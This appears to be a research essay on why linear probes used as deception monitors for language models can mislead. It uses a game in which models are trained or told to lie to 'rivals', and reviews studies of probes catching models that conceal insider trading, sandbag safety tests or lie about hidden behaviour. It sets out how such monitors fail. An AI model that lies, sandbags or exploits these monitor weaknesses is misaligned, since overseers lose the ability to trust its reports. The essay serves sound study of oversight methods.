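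Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial.

### One probe with two names

The expected answer e equals the secret bit t on ally trials and 1 − t on rival trials.

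A logistic probe is fitted by finding the direction that makes its training labels most probable. The expected answer (e) equals the truth (t) on every ally trial, so fitting to either label gives the same probe. Training on more ally trials or testing on held-out ones therefore can't show which of the two the probe has learned.

Now apply this probe to the rival trials. Let s₁ be its score on a random trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on a random trial where the bit is 0. Counting ties as one half,

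AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC for the expected answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

The order is reversed in the second line because a rival should receive "1" when the bit is 0. The right-hand sides add up to one regardless of the model's output or what the probe has learned.

For example, suppose two trials with a bit of 1 score −2 and 2, and two with a bit of 0 score 1 and 3. The trials with a bit of 1 score higher in only one of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the expected answer. The AUROC for the expected answer is always above chance when the AUROC for truth is below it.

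Another possibility is that the probe tracks the model's actual answer, which matches the expected answer on every trial if the model plays perfectly. Trials where the model makes a mistake could distinguish the two, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave every rival a false answer. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, always with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The table adds results from other models, some of which Jayabahu instructed to play the game but did not train.

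| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

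The models in the last two rows never learned the game properly. Each gave rivals the same value regardless of the bit, so the value was false about half the time. Their probes fitted on allies did not reverse, so identical labels can lead to a reversal but don't always.

The probes fitted on both kinds of trial differ from sign-flipped ally-fitted probes, which would rank the rival trials correctly and the ally trials backwards. A linear probe also cannot get the bit by adding up the expected answer and the user's role, because the bit equals the expected answer for allies and its opposite for rivals.

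Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Because the letters change on every trial, a probe cannot succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write. It also cannot succeed by detecting whether the user is a rival, since the AUROC compares rival trials only with one another. In a version of the game without letter codes, removing the direction that distinguishes the two possible output digits barely changed the results.

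The comparison is uneven, though, because the probes fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 training examples and the ally-fitted ones had about 350. Jayabahu did not run a test with equal numbers. I doubt that this explains the reversal, since too little data usually moves an AUROC towards 0.5 rather than 0, and ally-fitted probes with equally few examples reached 1.000 at earlier layers. It matters more that only the probes fitted on both kinds had labelled rival trials to learn from, because a monitor for a model that nobody has yet caught lying would not have such examples.

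A probe may also read the bit without the model using it. In the trained Gemma, pushing activations along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In the instructed Gemma, the ally-fitted direction changed answers much more, although it predicted the truth less accurately.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Fitting a new probe for each condition can create differences that a frozen probe does not show. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction about rivals, ranging from a hint to a demand that it always lie, without changing the model's weights. Probes fitted separately on each version's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A probe fitted on one version and then frozen had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

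The gap was largest under the strictest instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both probes had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The model lied almost as often under another version of the instruction, about 80 percent of the time, yet the probe refitted for that version scored 0.998. The low score is therefore poor evidence that the strictest wording made the model hide the truth.

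However, a frozen probe can miss information that is still there. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on this game to a different task without refitting them, one scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Researchers who want to know whether a prompt or further training has changed a model's representation should report the refitted score to show whether the information is available, and the frozen score to show whether an existing detector still works.

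### When the prompt contains the truth

The access flag has a value only in the prompt, so the model has no memory of it (M) and its true value (W) is whatever the context (C) states. A probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may therefore be reading a copy of the system prompt. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result. The game shows that a model can contradict its context while the information in that context stays readable, but it does not show that a remembered fact stays readable when a user contradicts it.

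In a harder version of the game, the model can't copy the answer from the prompt. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q. The model has to work out that the bit is 0. Other prompts swap the numbers or use "more than", so the answer depends on both the numbers and the rule.

In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes fitted on both kinds of trial could not read the inferred bit up to layer 16 but read it perfectly by layer 24. A bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, other probes could already decode which queue was longer and which rule applied, so the model seems to combine the two later. Probes fitted on two of the four prompt templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on.

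In this version, labels also coincided when the training prompts used only one form of the rule, because the bit then always matched which queue was longer. The probe learned to detect the longer queue and scored 0.000 at two layers when the rule was reversed.

The inferred-bit results are weaker evidence about lying, because the model got only about three quarters of the ally questions right and, in one run, lied to rivals only 54.5 percent of the time. Three attempts to train models to play this version failed. The model had to infer the bit, but everything it needed was still in the prompt.

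An older experiment comes closer to testing memory. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. For example, when asked whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, the model had to answer based on whether the city was in the Eastern Hemisphere. The prompt gave only the city's name, so the correct answer had to come from memory.

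Mallen and colleagues pointed out that a probe fitted on Alice's questions could be learning either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer even on Bob's questions, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. On the hemisphere questions, a logistic probe fitted on Alice's easier items had an AUROC of about 0.84 on Bob's harder ones, close to the ceiling of 0.87. This is better evidence than the flag game that a probe can still read a remembered fact when the model gives a different answer. But the models had at most 12 billion parameters, and their mistakes came from training rather than from a user's claims.

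### Probes as deception monitors

This ambiguity matters for deception monitors, which are meant to flag a model's lies during use. In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The statement's truth cannot help it do this, because the statement is the same under both instructions.

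If a model writes its own replies instead, the instruction may or may not match whether it lies. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, the two labels agree at a rate of

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d is the share of replies that are lies under each instruction. One Gemma-2-9B set-up in Jayabahu's game never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed completely. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 and 68.8 percent of the time, for an agreement rate of 78.5 percent. The other 21.5 percent of replies are the ones that could show whether a probe detects lies or instructions.

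Later tests found many weaknesses in these monitors. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7 percent. The original pair of instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. The best of their other pairs reached 0.697, but they found it only by testing on that same set. Jayabahu cautions that coinciding labels may not have caused such failures.

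Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the code released with the original probe set the threshold for flagging a reply from individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, the share of lies the probe caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to lie about hidden behaviour. One kind of model assumed that the user was female, for instance by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for these assumptions. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the trained lies, barely better than guessing. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's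 scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but its threshold no longer worked.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. In one example, the task is to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.170, and one trained on plain facts scored 0.070. A third, trained on 129,776 responses, scored 0.032, so a shortage of data does not explain the low scores.

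Their own probe, which they had also trained on instructed wrong answers, scored 1.000. Training on these answers is the same remedy as fitting on both ally and rival trials, but it may leave other confusions. On Gemma 4, a probe based on asking the model whether it lied passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when the model was playing a persona.

Other kinds of lie detector have the same problem. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that used only the text of answers to spot deliberate underperformance. It had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, so it caught 89 percent of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2 percent when they came from the same one.

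### A test set for world, memory and context

The same argument applies to a probe that might track the world, the model's memory or the supplied context. For bare statements of facts the model knows, labels based on the world and labels based on the model's memory are identical. Adding passages that agree with the model makes labels based on the context identical too. False passages about known facts separate the context labels from the other two, which still match. To separate those two, researchers also need facts that the model has wrong.

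The table shows the AUROC, measured against the truth, that three idealised probes would get on each type of item. Each probe's score is exactly W, M or C, with 0 where the label is absent. Each type has equal numbers of true and false statements.

| Item type | World tracker | Memory tracker | Context tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, no context | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Known fact, true context | 1 | 1 | 1 |
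| Known fact, false context | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fact the model has wrong, no context | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fact the model has wrong, context corrects it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fact the model has wrong, context repeats the error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar fact, true context | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar fact, false context | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

No real probe can track the world directly, so a perfect score on facts the model has learned incorrectly, with no context to correct them, is suspicious. The researchers may have misjudged which facts the model has learned, the wording may reveal the answer, or the weights may hold traces of the correct fact alongside the error.

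Pooling the item types can hide these differences. Suppose a test set contains only known facts with context, and the context is false for a share q of both the true and the false statements. A context tracker then gets every comparison right when both statements have true context and half of the points when only one does, so its AUROC is

(1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q.

If one item in ten has false context, a probe that ignores the model's memory still scores 0.90. If half the test items are known facts with false context and half are wrongly learned facts with correct context, a probe that tracks the model's memory and one that tracks the context both score 0.5. Both would look useless, although each ranks one half of the items perfectly and the other half exactly backwards. Researchers should therefore report the AUROC for each item type separately.

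The test set also needs to separate all of these from the expected answer. One way is to give every conflict item two different instructions. For known facts with a false passage, the AUROCs would be:

| Instruction | Memory tracker | Context tracker | Expected-answer tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from your own knowledge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer from the passage | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With only one of these instructions, the expected-answer tracker would look exactly like one of the other two.

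Parts of this design already exist. Researchers could apply probes to Li and colleagues' prompts, which vary the claims from users and documents. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times to establish what a model believes, but they kept only the questions it answered correctly. This removed the items that separate W from M. A test of all three readings should keep questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer and set aside those on which its answers vary.

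Researchers should freeze the probe before the test and include items in its training set on which the competing labels differ. To fit a memory probe, for example, they could label statements by M and include both false passages about facts the model knows and correct passages about facts it has wrong. Comparing this probe with one fitted on the same number of items without conflicts would show how much the conflicts help. Holding out whole topics and templates would make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the wording.

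To train a lie detector, researchers must also label what the model judges to be true after reading the prompt, which they cannot determine from the test design alone. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran into this problem when they trained language models to classify their own replies as lies or honest answers. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, then looked for replies that contradicted it under pressure. When another model rechecked their labels, about a quarter changed, especially for sycophancy, where some answers had probably changed at random. Their detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. One explanation they suggest is that the prompts sometimes changed what the model believed, in which case the detectors would have learned to recognise a change of context.
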